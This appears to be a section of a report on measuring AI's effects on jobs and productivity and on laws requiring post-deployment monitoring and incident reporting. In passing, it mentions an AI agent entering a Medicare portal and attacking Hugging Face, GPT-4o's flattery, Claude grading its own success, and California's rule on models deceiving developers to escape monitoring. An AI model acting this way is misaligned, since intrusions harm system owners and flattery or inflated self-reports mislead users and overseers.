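| Total | 100% | | | 65% | 40% |

The clerk's observed exposure of 40% is not the share of clerks' work that AI does, because a task counts as covered once its use passes the minimum, whether a few clerks or all of them use Claude for it. The requests needn't even come from clerks, since estate agents' letters might match the same task. If people switched from working on the letters with Claude to having it write them automatically, observed exposure would rise from 40% to 50%, even if the number of letters stayed the same.

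In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94% and observed exposure was 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had no observed exposure because their tasks appeared too rarely in the data.

Massenkoff and McCrory take the gap between 94% theoretical exposure and 33% observed exposure in computer and mathematical jobs as evidence that AI is far from reaching its theoretical capability. Some of the gap comes from how the measure weights different kinds of use. If people in these jobs used Claude for every task but always worked on the tasks together with it, observed exposure could not exceed 50%. The measure also counts only Claude, so a task that people do entirely with ChatGPT counts as uncovered. The remaining gap is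 probably still large, but its exact size depends on measurement choices unrelated to what workers use.

Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that they made judgment calls at every step, and report that occupations keep almost the same ranking under many other choices. The stable ranking is good evidence that programmers are more exposed than cooks, but much weaker evidence for the 33% figure, because every occupation's score could be too high or too low without changing the order.

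They also compared observed exposure with the US government's forecasts of job growth from 2024 to 2034. For every 10 percentage points of additional exposure, forecast growth was 0.6 points lower, but theoretical exposure alone showed no such relationship. This is a modest check because, as they note, past government forecasts added little to what simply extending existing trends would have predicted.

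### One company's customers

*Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that about 3.4% of US workers have computer or mathematical jobs, but tasks from those jobs account for 32% of conversations in the Claude chat product and 52% of business use. Tasks from food preparation jobs, which make up 8.8% of employment, account for only 0.7% of conversations. Collecting more data from the same customers wouldn't correct this imbalance.

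To see how much this matters, Yin and Ogut rebuilt Massenkoff and McCrory's measure with data from different products and kept everything else in their analysis the same. When they replaced Anthropic's consumer data with its business data, the estimated relationship between exposure and employment changed sign. They then adjusted for the imbalance by dividing each occupation's score by this ratio:

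representation = occupation's share of conversations / occupation's share of employment

For computer and mathematical jobs in the chat product, the ratio is 32 / 3.4, or about 9. The adjustment weakened the relationship between exposure and the government's growth forecasts by 45%.

The size of that reduction is uncertain because the occupation's share of conversations comes from the task match. Managers make up 7% of US employment but only 4% of sessions. They are underrepresented among Claude's users by that measure, and the adjustment would raise their score. But they make up 23% of survey respondents, which suggests they are heavily overrepresented. Managers may have been more willing than others to answer the survey, but the gap between 4% and 23% is too large to ignore.

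Yin and Ogut also say the original measure weights theoretical exposure by each occupation's share of conversations. But Massenkoff and McCrory describe a minimum level of use, above which extra conversations make no difference. Their measure may therefore be less sensitive to the mix of customers than this test suggests. The basic criticism still holds, because a task that only cooks do is less likely to reach the minimum if few cooks use Claude.

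### Claude as judge of its own success

The January edition's measure of success affects forecasts of economic growth. After allowing for Claude's failures and the work of checking its output, Anthropic lowered an estimate of AI's contribution to US productivity growth from 1.8% a year to between 1% and 1.2%, according to iAfrica's *Anthropic Economic Index Finds AI Use Concentrated in Coding*. But Anthropic uses Claude to assess from the transcript whether it succeeded, and the transcript may not show errors that users find later, such as a wrong formula copied into their accounts.

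If Claude completes 60 of 100 tasks correctly, then classifies all 60 and 10 of the 40 failures as successes, its reported success rate will be 70%. Human readers might not do much better, since the people who judged transcripts for the ChatGPT study often disagreed about whether users were satisfied. Anthropic could learn more by checking a sample of results outside the conversation, such as whether the code ran or whether the customer had to contact the company again.

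The same problem affects comparisons between users. The fifth edition found that experienced users succeeded about 4 percentage points more often than newcomers at the same tasks, which Anthropic interpreted as learning, according to The Decoder. Experienced users may get better results, but they may also write clearer requests and end their conversations more tidily, which could make Claude more likely to judge that it had succeeded.

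### Replacement, assistance and new demand

Even an accurate count of AI use doesn't show what happens to the people who do the work. A company that starts sending Claude 1,000 documents a month to translate may have dismissed its translators, may have translators who use Claude for first drafts, or may be translating newsletters it would previously have left in English. The logs could look the same in all three cases.

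The distinction between automation and augmentation doesn't show whether Claude has replaced a worker, because it describes how somebody works with Claude. When a translator sends a document with a single instruction and then corrects the result by hand, the task counts as automation in the Index, but she still has her job. A manager who works through a translation with Claude over twenty messages is using it for augmentation, even if he used to pay a translator.

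Massenkoff and McCrory give automated use more weight because they expect it to predict effects on jobs better. This is a reasonable guess, but only employment data can test it. Yin and Ogut argue that usage data are better for detecting help to current users than the replacement of workers, since displaced workers no longer appear in the logs. For example, to tell whether Claude helped a company's translators or replaced them, a researcher would need to know how many translators the company employed and how many documents it translated before and after it adopted Claude.

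### Surveys of workers and firms

Surveys can include people who don't use AI, which logs can't. Bick and colleagues found that in four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used generative AI, but that only one occupation out of six had a rate above 70%. No task had a rate above 70%. Differences between tasks explained about 11% of the variation in use, and adding differences between workers raised this to 44%. Two accountants with the same duties may therefore use AI to very different extents, although both have the same exposure score.

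These surveys also have weaknesses. Bick and colleagues recruited people from an online panel, though their results closely match official statistics on earnings and industries. The US Census Bureau also asks households about AI use, but Yin and Ogut note that a single round of such surveys often includes too few people to produce reliable figures for detailed occupations.

Statistical agencies also survey firms, and the results can differ sharply from those from surveys of workers, even if everyone answers correctly. An economy might have 90 firms of five people and 10 firms of 500. If a fifth of the staff at each large firm use AI and nobody at the small firms does, then 10% of firms use AI, 92% of workers are at a firm that uses it, and 18% of workers use it themselves. An agency could accurately publish any of these figures as the adoption rate.

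The wording of the question also affects survey results. Asking whether a firm uses AI to produce its goods or services could exclude an office where staff use a chatbot only for email. The manager answering for a firm may also not know that employees use AI through personal accounts. Worker surveys are better at finding this hidden use. Firm surveys are more useful for studying whether AI replaces workers, because researchers can compare a firm's answers with its payroll before and after it adopted AI.

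## Effects on employment and output

Many young people already blame AI for a difficult job market. In a 2026 survey by the recruitment site ZipRecruiter, 47% of recent US graduates said that AI had affected hiring in their field, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Their unemployment rate in June was 5.7%, compared with 4.1% for all workers. These figures alone don't show that AI is responsible. The argument that AI has cut jobs has four premises:

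1. Some occupations are more exposed to AI than others.
2. Employment in the exposed occupations fell relative to employment in the rest.
3. The timing of the fall fits the spread of AI.
4. Nothing else explains the fall.

Occupations clearly differ in their exposure to AI, though their exact scores depend on how researchers calculate them. Economists disagree mostly about how large the fall in employment is, when it began and what caused it.

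### Comparing changes in two groups

Employment in occupations exposed to AI can fall for reasons that affect every occupation, such as a recession. Economists therefore often use difference-in-differences, in which they subtract the change in employment in less exposed occupations from the change in more exposed ones over the same period.

The table applies this calculation to results from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of US payrolls. Each group starts with an illustrative 1,000 workers in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

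| Workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupations | 1,000 | 890 | −11% |
| Less exposed occupations | 1,000 | 1,100 | +10% |
| Difference between the changes | | | −21 points |

The more exposed occupations had 890 young workers in June 2026, 19% fewer than the 1,100 they would have had if they had kept pace with the others. The 19% shortfall is the study's headline figure.

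The method assumes that both groups would have changed at the same rate without AI, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without AI, but they can check whether the groups were changing at the same rate before AI was introduced.

Employment in the exposed occupations fell by 11%, and the rest of the 19% gap comes from growth in less exposed occupations, so the 19% is not the share of jobs that disappeared. The method can also count the same person twice. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 young people, and 100 become electricians instead of bookkeepers. The exposed group falls to 900 and the other rises to 1,100, which gives a shortfall of 18% even though everybody has a job. In the payroll data, total employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by 1.9%, so growth in the less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline.

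### Young workers in the payroll data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms, to follow a fixed set of US firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers divided occupations into five groups by theoretical exposure to AI and counted the top two as more exposed. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% after November 2022, and employment in the most exposed group rose by about 4%, so the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses.

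The decline was mainly among young workers. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the more exposed occupations grew by about 10%. A general slump in programming or customer service would probably have hurt these workers too. Employers don't seem to have dismissed more young people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, while a gap in hiring opened between the two groups.

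By the simple comparison in the table, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The study's first edition, in August 2025, reported a 13% decline, but that figure was adjusted for changes that affected whole firms, so comparing it with the 19% would suggest an increase of six points rather than four. The adjusted estimates later proved sensitive to how the researchers processed the data, and the 2026 edition emphasises the simple comparison.

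The choice of exposure measure makes little difference. With five alternative measures, employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations still fell by 10% to 13%. How people use AI seems to matter more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Economic Index's estimates of automated and augmentative use of Claude in each occupation, and found that young workers' employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of additional automation. Augmentation had no clear relationship with young workers' employment, but workers over 40 did slightly better where it was more common.

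This supports the guess behind observed exposure, that automated use better predicts effects on jobs. But Anthropic released the usage data from March 2025 onwards, when young workers' employment had been falling for some time. A firm with too few junior staff might give their routine tasks to Claude, in which case the missing hires would have caused the automation. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring exposure for each college major, based on the occupations its graduates entered before generative AI spread.

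ADP's payroll data also overrepresents large firms and people in occupations exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. In the payroll data, young workers' employment growth was 13.2 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the government survey, it was only 2.2 points lower, with a confidence interval from 5.5 points lower to 1.1 points higher.

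The two sources show similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. Some young people may also have found jobs at firms outside the payroll sample, such as start-ups. The study is therefore good evidence that young people's employment has weakened in exposed office jobs, but the 19% figure is probably too high for the whole economy.

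### Unemployment and first jobs

In a study published by Anthropic in March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory looked for job losses in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households. They compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI to the 30% who had none. The difference between the two groups' unemployment rates has hardly changed since the release of ChatGPT.

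They estimate that they could have detected a rise of about 1 percentage point. If unemployment among exposed workers had doubled from 3% to 6%, they should have seen it. The unemployment rate for the whole US workforce roughly doubled in the recession of 2007–2009. A decline in hiring limited to young workers could be too small to detect. If 8% of exposed workers were aged 22 to 25 and employers had hired 19% fewer of them than they would have otherwise, the missing workers would amount to 1.5% of the exposed workforce. If half of them were unemployed and the rest had found other work or gone back to college, the unemployment rate among exposed workers would rise by less than 1 point.

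The survey classifies unemployed people by their previous job, so people looking for their first job aren't counted in the exposed group. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also measured the share of people aged 22 to 25 who started a new job each month. The share starting jobs in unexposed occupations stayed at about 2%, while the share entering the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, entry into exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022.

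That result is only just statistically significant, and surveys often record job changes inaccurately. Some of the young people may also have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or returned to education. But the researchers found no such fall among workers over 25, which matches the age pattern in the payroll data. Anthropic first published the graph with the two groups' labels reversed and corrected it on 8 March, according to TechInformed.

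The most recent US test covers the graduates of 2026. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the same household survey, up to August, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had left education with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. Unemployment in this group is normally almost two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared June, July and August with the same months in the previous four years.

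Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The official rate leaves out people who want a job but have not recently looked for one. Including them added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment. It is weaker evidence against a slow decline, because the comparison years, 2022 to 2025, include most of the period when the payroll gap opened. If AI had gradually raised graduate unemployment in those summers as well, 2026 would stand out less. Unemployment figures also leave out graduates who wanted to be programmers but work in restaurants, because they count as employed.

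### Results from other countries

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations and linked their answers to official employment records. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports that they found no significant effect on earnings or hours, although productivity increased. The advantage of this design is that the researchers knew who used AI and did not have to infer it from occupations. But a survey of employed people is poorly suited to finding young people who were not hired, and the data predate the widespread use of agents.

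In October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Fewer people were also leaving permanent jobs, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. This resembles the American pattern of slower hiring without widespread dismissals.

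Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites a Swedish study that found a decline among young workers and a German one that found no significant relationship after accounting for remote work and the recession. A study of job advertisements in 110 economies found a relative decline in exposed occupations, but it was not significantly stronger for junior jobs than for senior ones.

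Some widely reported figures lack a proper comparison. IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First* reports a Bank of Korea finding that 94% of the fall in youth employment between June 2022 and June 2026 was in highly exposed industries. Interpreting this requires knowing what share of young people worked in those industries at the start. The article also reports a Goldman Sachs finding that US call-centre employment is 39% below its historical trend. That figure depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, which is harder to defend than a comparison with similar jobs over the same period.

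### When the decline began

Young people's employment in exposed occupations held up comparatively well during the pandemic, before ChatGPT was released, because office staff could work from home while restaurants and shops closed. In a longer set of payroll records, it rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points on the same measure.

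Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the end of the pandemic boom explains only about 13 of these 30 points. By November 2022 the exposed occupations were roughly back to their pre-pandemic position, and they kept declining for more than three years. This is a strong argument against the pandemic being the only cause, but it also shows that the two groups did not have parallel trends.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) measures how long graduates took to find their first job. It finds that the class of 2022 and later classes took longer to enter occupations highly exposed to AI. The deterioration began months before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't have started it.

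AI also spread too slowly at first to explain an immediate fall. Only 3.7% of US firms reported using it in September 2023, according to Census Bureau figures cited by the research group Employ America. Some employees used chatbots without telling their managers, but managers who didn't know had no reason to hire fewer people because of it. Firms may have delayed hiring because they expected AI to improve, though that is hard to verify.

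In a follow-up report in February 2026, the Stanford researchers broadened their range for the start of meaningful effects to between 2022 and 2024, according to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026). A start in 2024 would fit the spread of AI better, and the two groups in Massenkoff and McCrory's data visibly diverge that year. But if AI had little effect before 2024, something else must have caused the part of the gap that opened earlier.

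The timing of AI's effects on employment may be easier to see in freelance work, because clients can stop ordering it at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online platform where writing jobs had fallen by 2%, and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, four months after ChatGPT's release. These are small effects in a small market, but they appeared quickly and in the kind of work ChatGPT could do.

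### Interest rates, remote work and education

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and firms tend to hire less when borrowing is expensive. Economists at Google proposed this explanation for the Stanford findings, Fortune (2026) reports. Other researchers blame remote work, perhaps because beginners learn less from colleagues they rarely meet.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested such explanations by adding controls to compare occupations that are similar in some other respect. The table shows young workers' employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. The intervals are calculated from the study's standard errors.

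| Occupations made comparable in | Difference in growth | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 points | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates make almost no difference in this test. Construction and other occupations that are sensitive to them tend to have low exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. However, the researchers' measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected software companies and other employers of office workers.

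Studies disagree about how much remote work explains the link between AI exposure and the decline in junior hiring. Rost and Stephany explain that Lambert and Schindler found a much weaker link once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that method as closely as they could, but in payroll data exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. They suggest that the difference comes from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and classified people as junior by role instead of age.

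People can often do AI-exposed jobs from home, so there are few occupations in which to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work. Bank tellers and receptionists are exceptions, because their work is exposed to AI but they usually can't do it remotely. Young workers' employment also grew more slowly in exposed occupations of this kind, so remote work can't be the whole explanation. It may still contribute, and Fairlie and Wu found some evidence linking it to graduate unemployment in 2026.

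Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates weakens the result most. It roughly halves the gap, and the remainder could be due to chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give two interpretations. AI may be best at reproducing the formal knowledge that colleges teach, in which case this comparison removes part of AI's own effect. Alternatively, graduates may face separate problems, such as pandemic disruption to their education, in which case the original, larger estimate wrongly attributes those problems to AI.

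The researchers found a gap between more and less exposed jobs among occupations with few graduates, which suggests that education isn't the only cause. But the control changes the estimate substantially, and the data can't show which interpretation is correct. Even the smaller estimate of about 9 points may reflect unmeasured causes, so it isn't a measure of AI's effect.

Young people also suffer more than others when firms stop hiring for any reason, because they are looking for their first job. *Class of 2026*, from the US research institute EPI, calls the low hiring rate a major cause of young graduates' difficulties. A general hiring slowdown would explain why dismissals have not risen, but it explains less well why young people have lost ground mainly in occupations exposed to AI, including those that don't require a degree.

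Employers' plans provide some evidence about the cause. Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026. They asked each manager to imagine a lasting need for extra staff, and described the work as standardised or complex, chosen at random. Managers who read about complex work were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Managers also expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced workers over the next two years, and to reduce their hiring of beginners more.

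The experiment shows that the type of work affects what managers say they would do. It doesn't show how many people they will hire, and firms don't always carry out their plans. Still, the answers make it more plausible that AI accounts for some of the decline in junior hiring, especially since two thirds of the respondents used AI at least several times a week.

### From faster coding to finished software

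Claims about productivity often rely on people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them. In early 2025, METR tested such estimates by asking 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. It randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

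That result applies to a few experts using tools that are now obsolete. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, many programmers did not want to work without AI, which made it difficult to find people for the comparison group. Some also withheld the tasks they most wanted to use AI for. METR said in 2026 that AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, but that it could not measure the effect reliably with this design.

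Larger trials had found gains from an earlier kind of assistant that suggests the next few lines of code. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three experiments in which companies gave the assistant to randomly chosen developers. Among 4,867 developers, those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%, so even trials with thousands of people can leave the size of the gain uncertain.

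Developers can complete more tasks without producing more useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used a form of difference-in-differences, matching developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not and comparing how their activity changed.

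They first counted commits, the individual sets of changes that developers save. Commits rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents and by 180% with autonomous agents. But the 180% increase in commits came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases, the versions that developers make available to users. Quartz (2026) reports an even wider gap for the latest tools, which produced 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases.

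Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, so the average release contains more than twice as many commits as before. The extra commits may have made the software better, or they may have been smaller or less useful. The study also can't fully rule out that developers adopt an agent just as they start a busy project, which would exaggerate the agent's effect. Releases are only a proxy for what users gain, since a new version can be worse than the old one.

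Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks, because people still have to decide what to build, check the code and approve it. Dubach cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain that found writing and testing code takes up about 25% to 35% of software development time. If the share is 30% and AI makes this work twice as fast, the total time falls by 15%, enough to produce about 18% more software. Even if AI did this work instantly, the total time would fall by 30%, and output could rise by at most about 43%.

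Code review can also slow down as the amount of code increases. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 people and found that 77.8% had more proposed changes to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. Developers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said the volume strained their attention and led to shallow or missed reviews. One said that colleagues wanted approval without a review.

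*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company with a "2x" mandate for its developers. The share of proposed changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Changes written with AI were larger than others and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. The company kept up by having more changes bypass human review, and later let AI approve some automatically.

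The company accepted AI-written changes as often as other changes, and the share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. This is mildly reassuring about quality, but developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and people were checking less of the code. To find out whether quality had held up, the company would also need to count failures that reached customers, including those discovered months later.

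Higher output per worker can lower employment, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on how much demand grows. If a software team can produce 30% more releases and customers want no more than before, the firm could manage with about 23% fewer developers. If lower costs lead customers to order 30% more software, the firm needs the same number of developers. If customers order 50% more, it has to hire.

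### Data that could settle the question

AI companies' usage data show how people use AI, but not whom firms hire. A graduate whom a firm never hired does not appear in the data on that firm's usage.

ADP's payroll records show whom firms hired, but the firms are anonymous, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not tell which had adopted AI and compared states instead. In the states where Claude use was highest relative to the workforce, employment of 22–25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19%, and the decline was smallest where use was lowest. This is what one would expect if AI reduced hiring, but states with a lot of AI use may also have more technology firms and more remote work.

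A better dataset would link, for each firm and month, the AI tools staff could use, how much they used them, the age and occupation of each person the firm hired or lost, and how much the firm produced. It would also follow people between firms, so that a graduate's move to a start-up would not be counted as a job loss. Records of college courses would help identify young people who trained for an exposed occupation but never entered it. The Danish study shows that researchers can link AI use to employment records, though they would need to repeat it with current tools and include people looking for work.

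Even with linked records, comparisons are hard to interpret because firms that adopt AI differ from those that don't. In France, firms that used AI intensively had the same overall employment as other firms. AI may have reduced hiring at these firms if they were successful and would otherwise have grown faster, or saved jobs if they were struggling and trying to cut costs.

A company with 200 offices could measure an agent's internal effects by introducing it in 100 randomly chosen offices a year before the rest, then comparing hiring, output and errors. This would miss the effects on competitors that lose business to the company and on graduates who find work elsewhere. To include those effects, a government or a group of employers would have to vary the timing across whole towns or regions and follow everyone who works or looks for work there.

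## Duties to monitor and checks by outsiders

Companies control most of what the public learns about how their AI systems behave after release. They decide what to measure, which figures to publish and whether anyone may check those figures. Lawmakers can limit that control by requiring companies to monitor their systems for problems, report serious incidents to an authority and let outsiders examine how well they monitored.

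These duties depend on one another. The deadline for a report usually runs from the day a company learns of an incident, so a company that doesn't monitor may never have anything to report. A deadline of 15 days from discovery would have let OpenAI report its agent's entry into the Medicare portal as late as 69 days after the event. Outsiders also need verification to tell whether a year without reports was safe.

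### The European rules

The EU AI Act treats "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, separately from general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on their performance for as long as they are in use, and Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. Businesses that use these systems must monitor them too. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

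These duties were due to start from August 2026. An amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The rules for general-purpose models already apply. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which normally include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, and track, document and report serious incidents.

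Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories promise to monitor their models after release, for example by collecting users' feedback and running anonymous reporting channels. They also promise to give independent evaluators access, with some exceptions. The code focuses on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large numbers of people or of important decision-makers. Signatories send their full reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary, so the public relies largely on the regulator to check them.

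### The American state laws

SB 53, California's main law on advanced AI, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year, according to Brookings, a US research institute. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, they must also send the state an assessment every three months of the risks from their internal use of models, and must not lie about catastrophic risks or whether they follow their framework.

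SB 53 lets each developer decide how to monitor its models, so developers mainly have to describe a plan and follow it. They must also describe how they use outside assessors, but SB 53 doesn't require an audit.

The definition of an incident is narrow. It includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The definition also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

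GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 would not have qualified. Most of the agent incidents of 2026 probably wouldn't have either, since they were mainly intrusions into computer systems. California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face under laws against public nuisance and unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

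Members of the public can also report incidents under SB 53, but they can't use California's public-records law to read the reports, according to a copy of the bill hosted by the law firm Sidley Austin. They can still compare a company's published promises with its conduct. Nolan reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026) that a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law with its latest model release, and that OpenAI disputed the accusation.

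Another California law, SB 243, is more relevant to emotional reliance. Since January 2026, operators of companion chatbots have had to follow a protocol for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must report each year how often they referred users to a crisis service. To interpret that number, the state would also need the number of users and the error rates of the classifier the operator uses to detect suicidal thoughts.

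New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but gives developers less time to report incidents. Two Illinois laws restrict particular uses of AI, which may prevent harm, but neither requires anyone to measure it. Since August 2025, one has barred companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. Since January 2026, the other has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, and has banned uses that discriminate.

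The table gives the reporting deadlines as of December 2026. The New York start date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days after the provider learns of it, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
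| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The same kinds of serious incident, to which the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
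| New York RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

Few of these rules deal with overreliance, and none requires anyone to measure effects on employment or output.

| Rule | Overreliance | Emergent behaviour | Economic effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Partly, through the rule on automation bias | Yes, if it affects safety or rights | No |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Only large-scale manipulation or serious harm | Yes, especially loss of control | No specific duty |
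| California SB 53 | No | Only if deadly or potentially catastrophic | No |
| California SB 243 | Partly, through suicidal thoughts | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Only serious safety incidents | No |
| Illinois therapy law | Restricts one use, with no duty to measure | No | No |
| Illinois employment law | No | No | Discrimination only, not the number of jobs |

A company could obey every rule in the table without learning how often its users accept wrong answers. A statistical office would need developers' usage data to measure effects on employment, but these rules don't require developers to supply it for that purpose.

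### Obstacles that practitioners describe

Even companies that want to monitor their systems find it difficult. Rao and colleagues report that many participants in the NIST workshops complained that they had no trusted standards. They weren't sure what to measure, how to measure it or what to do when they found something odd. One asked whether anybody had assessed the monitoring tools on sale. Without common definitions and tests, two companies can publish rates of harmful responses that measure different things.

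Companies also share little information. A developer may not know how people use its model unless the business that deployed it shares that information, and privacy promises to business customers can prevent this. Some participants didn't know where to report strange behaviour by a model, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

Competition discourages openness. Participants noted that companies have little incentive to report incidents and won't build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them. Monitoring also takes computing power and scarce specialists. One participant described waiting months for permission to run even studies that were exempt from the full rules on research with people. Another asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures were so common.

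Because companies volunteer so little information, records of incidents depend heavily on what journalists cover. A chatbot that insults a celebrity is therefore more likely to be recorded than one that gives thousands of people slightly bad advice about their pensions.

Rao and colleagues collected these complaints in the spring of 2025 and didn't measure how common each problem was. But the 2026 incidents support several of the complaints, since OpenAI's staff saw warning signs before the Hugging Face attack and didn't know what they meant.

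### The case for linking data

A count of incidents means little without a count of uses. Suppose a health ministry learns of 30 serious errors in hospital letters written with AI. If hospitals wrote 3,000 letters this way, the error rate is 1%, but if they wrote three million, it is 0.001%. The ministry would also need to know the error rate for letters written without AI and what happened to the patients.

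In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) describe how governments could bring such data together. They suggest asking the companies that host models how much use comes from each industry and region, asking application providers what people use AI for, and combining the answers with incident reports, surveys and economic statistics. Regional usage data, for example, would let a government check whether employment changes differently where people use AI more. They cite the Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets Britain's statistical office compel businesses to answer surveys, as a legal model. Voluntary reporting would bias the data towards the companies most willing to cooperate.

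Privacy is the most serious objection. People tell chatbots things they would not tell their families, and Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of these conversations would limit political freedom. They mention that monitoring could cover only businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. That would protect consumers' privacy but miss most emotional reliance, which develops in private conversations.

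Companies also worry about trade secrets, because figures for each industry would show competitors where demand is growing. Stein and colleagues reply that publishing some of this information could encourage useful competition. They also warn against promising companies complete confidentiality, because a regulator that keeps everything secret can end up putting commercial interests before public safety.

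Monitoring also needs funding. Stein and colleagues note from research on medicines that industry-funded monitoring can be of poor quality, while independent researchers need both money and access. Some disclosure requirements could backfire. For example, a company that must publish how many accounts it closed for misuse can lower that number by looking less hard for misuse.

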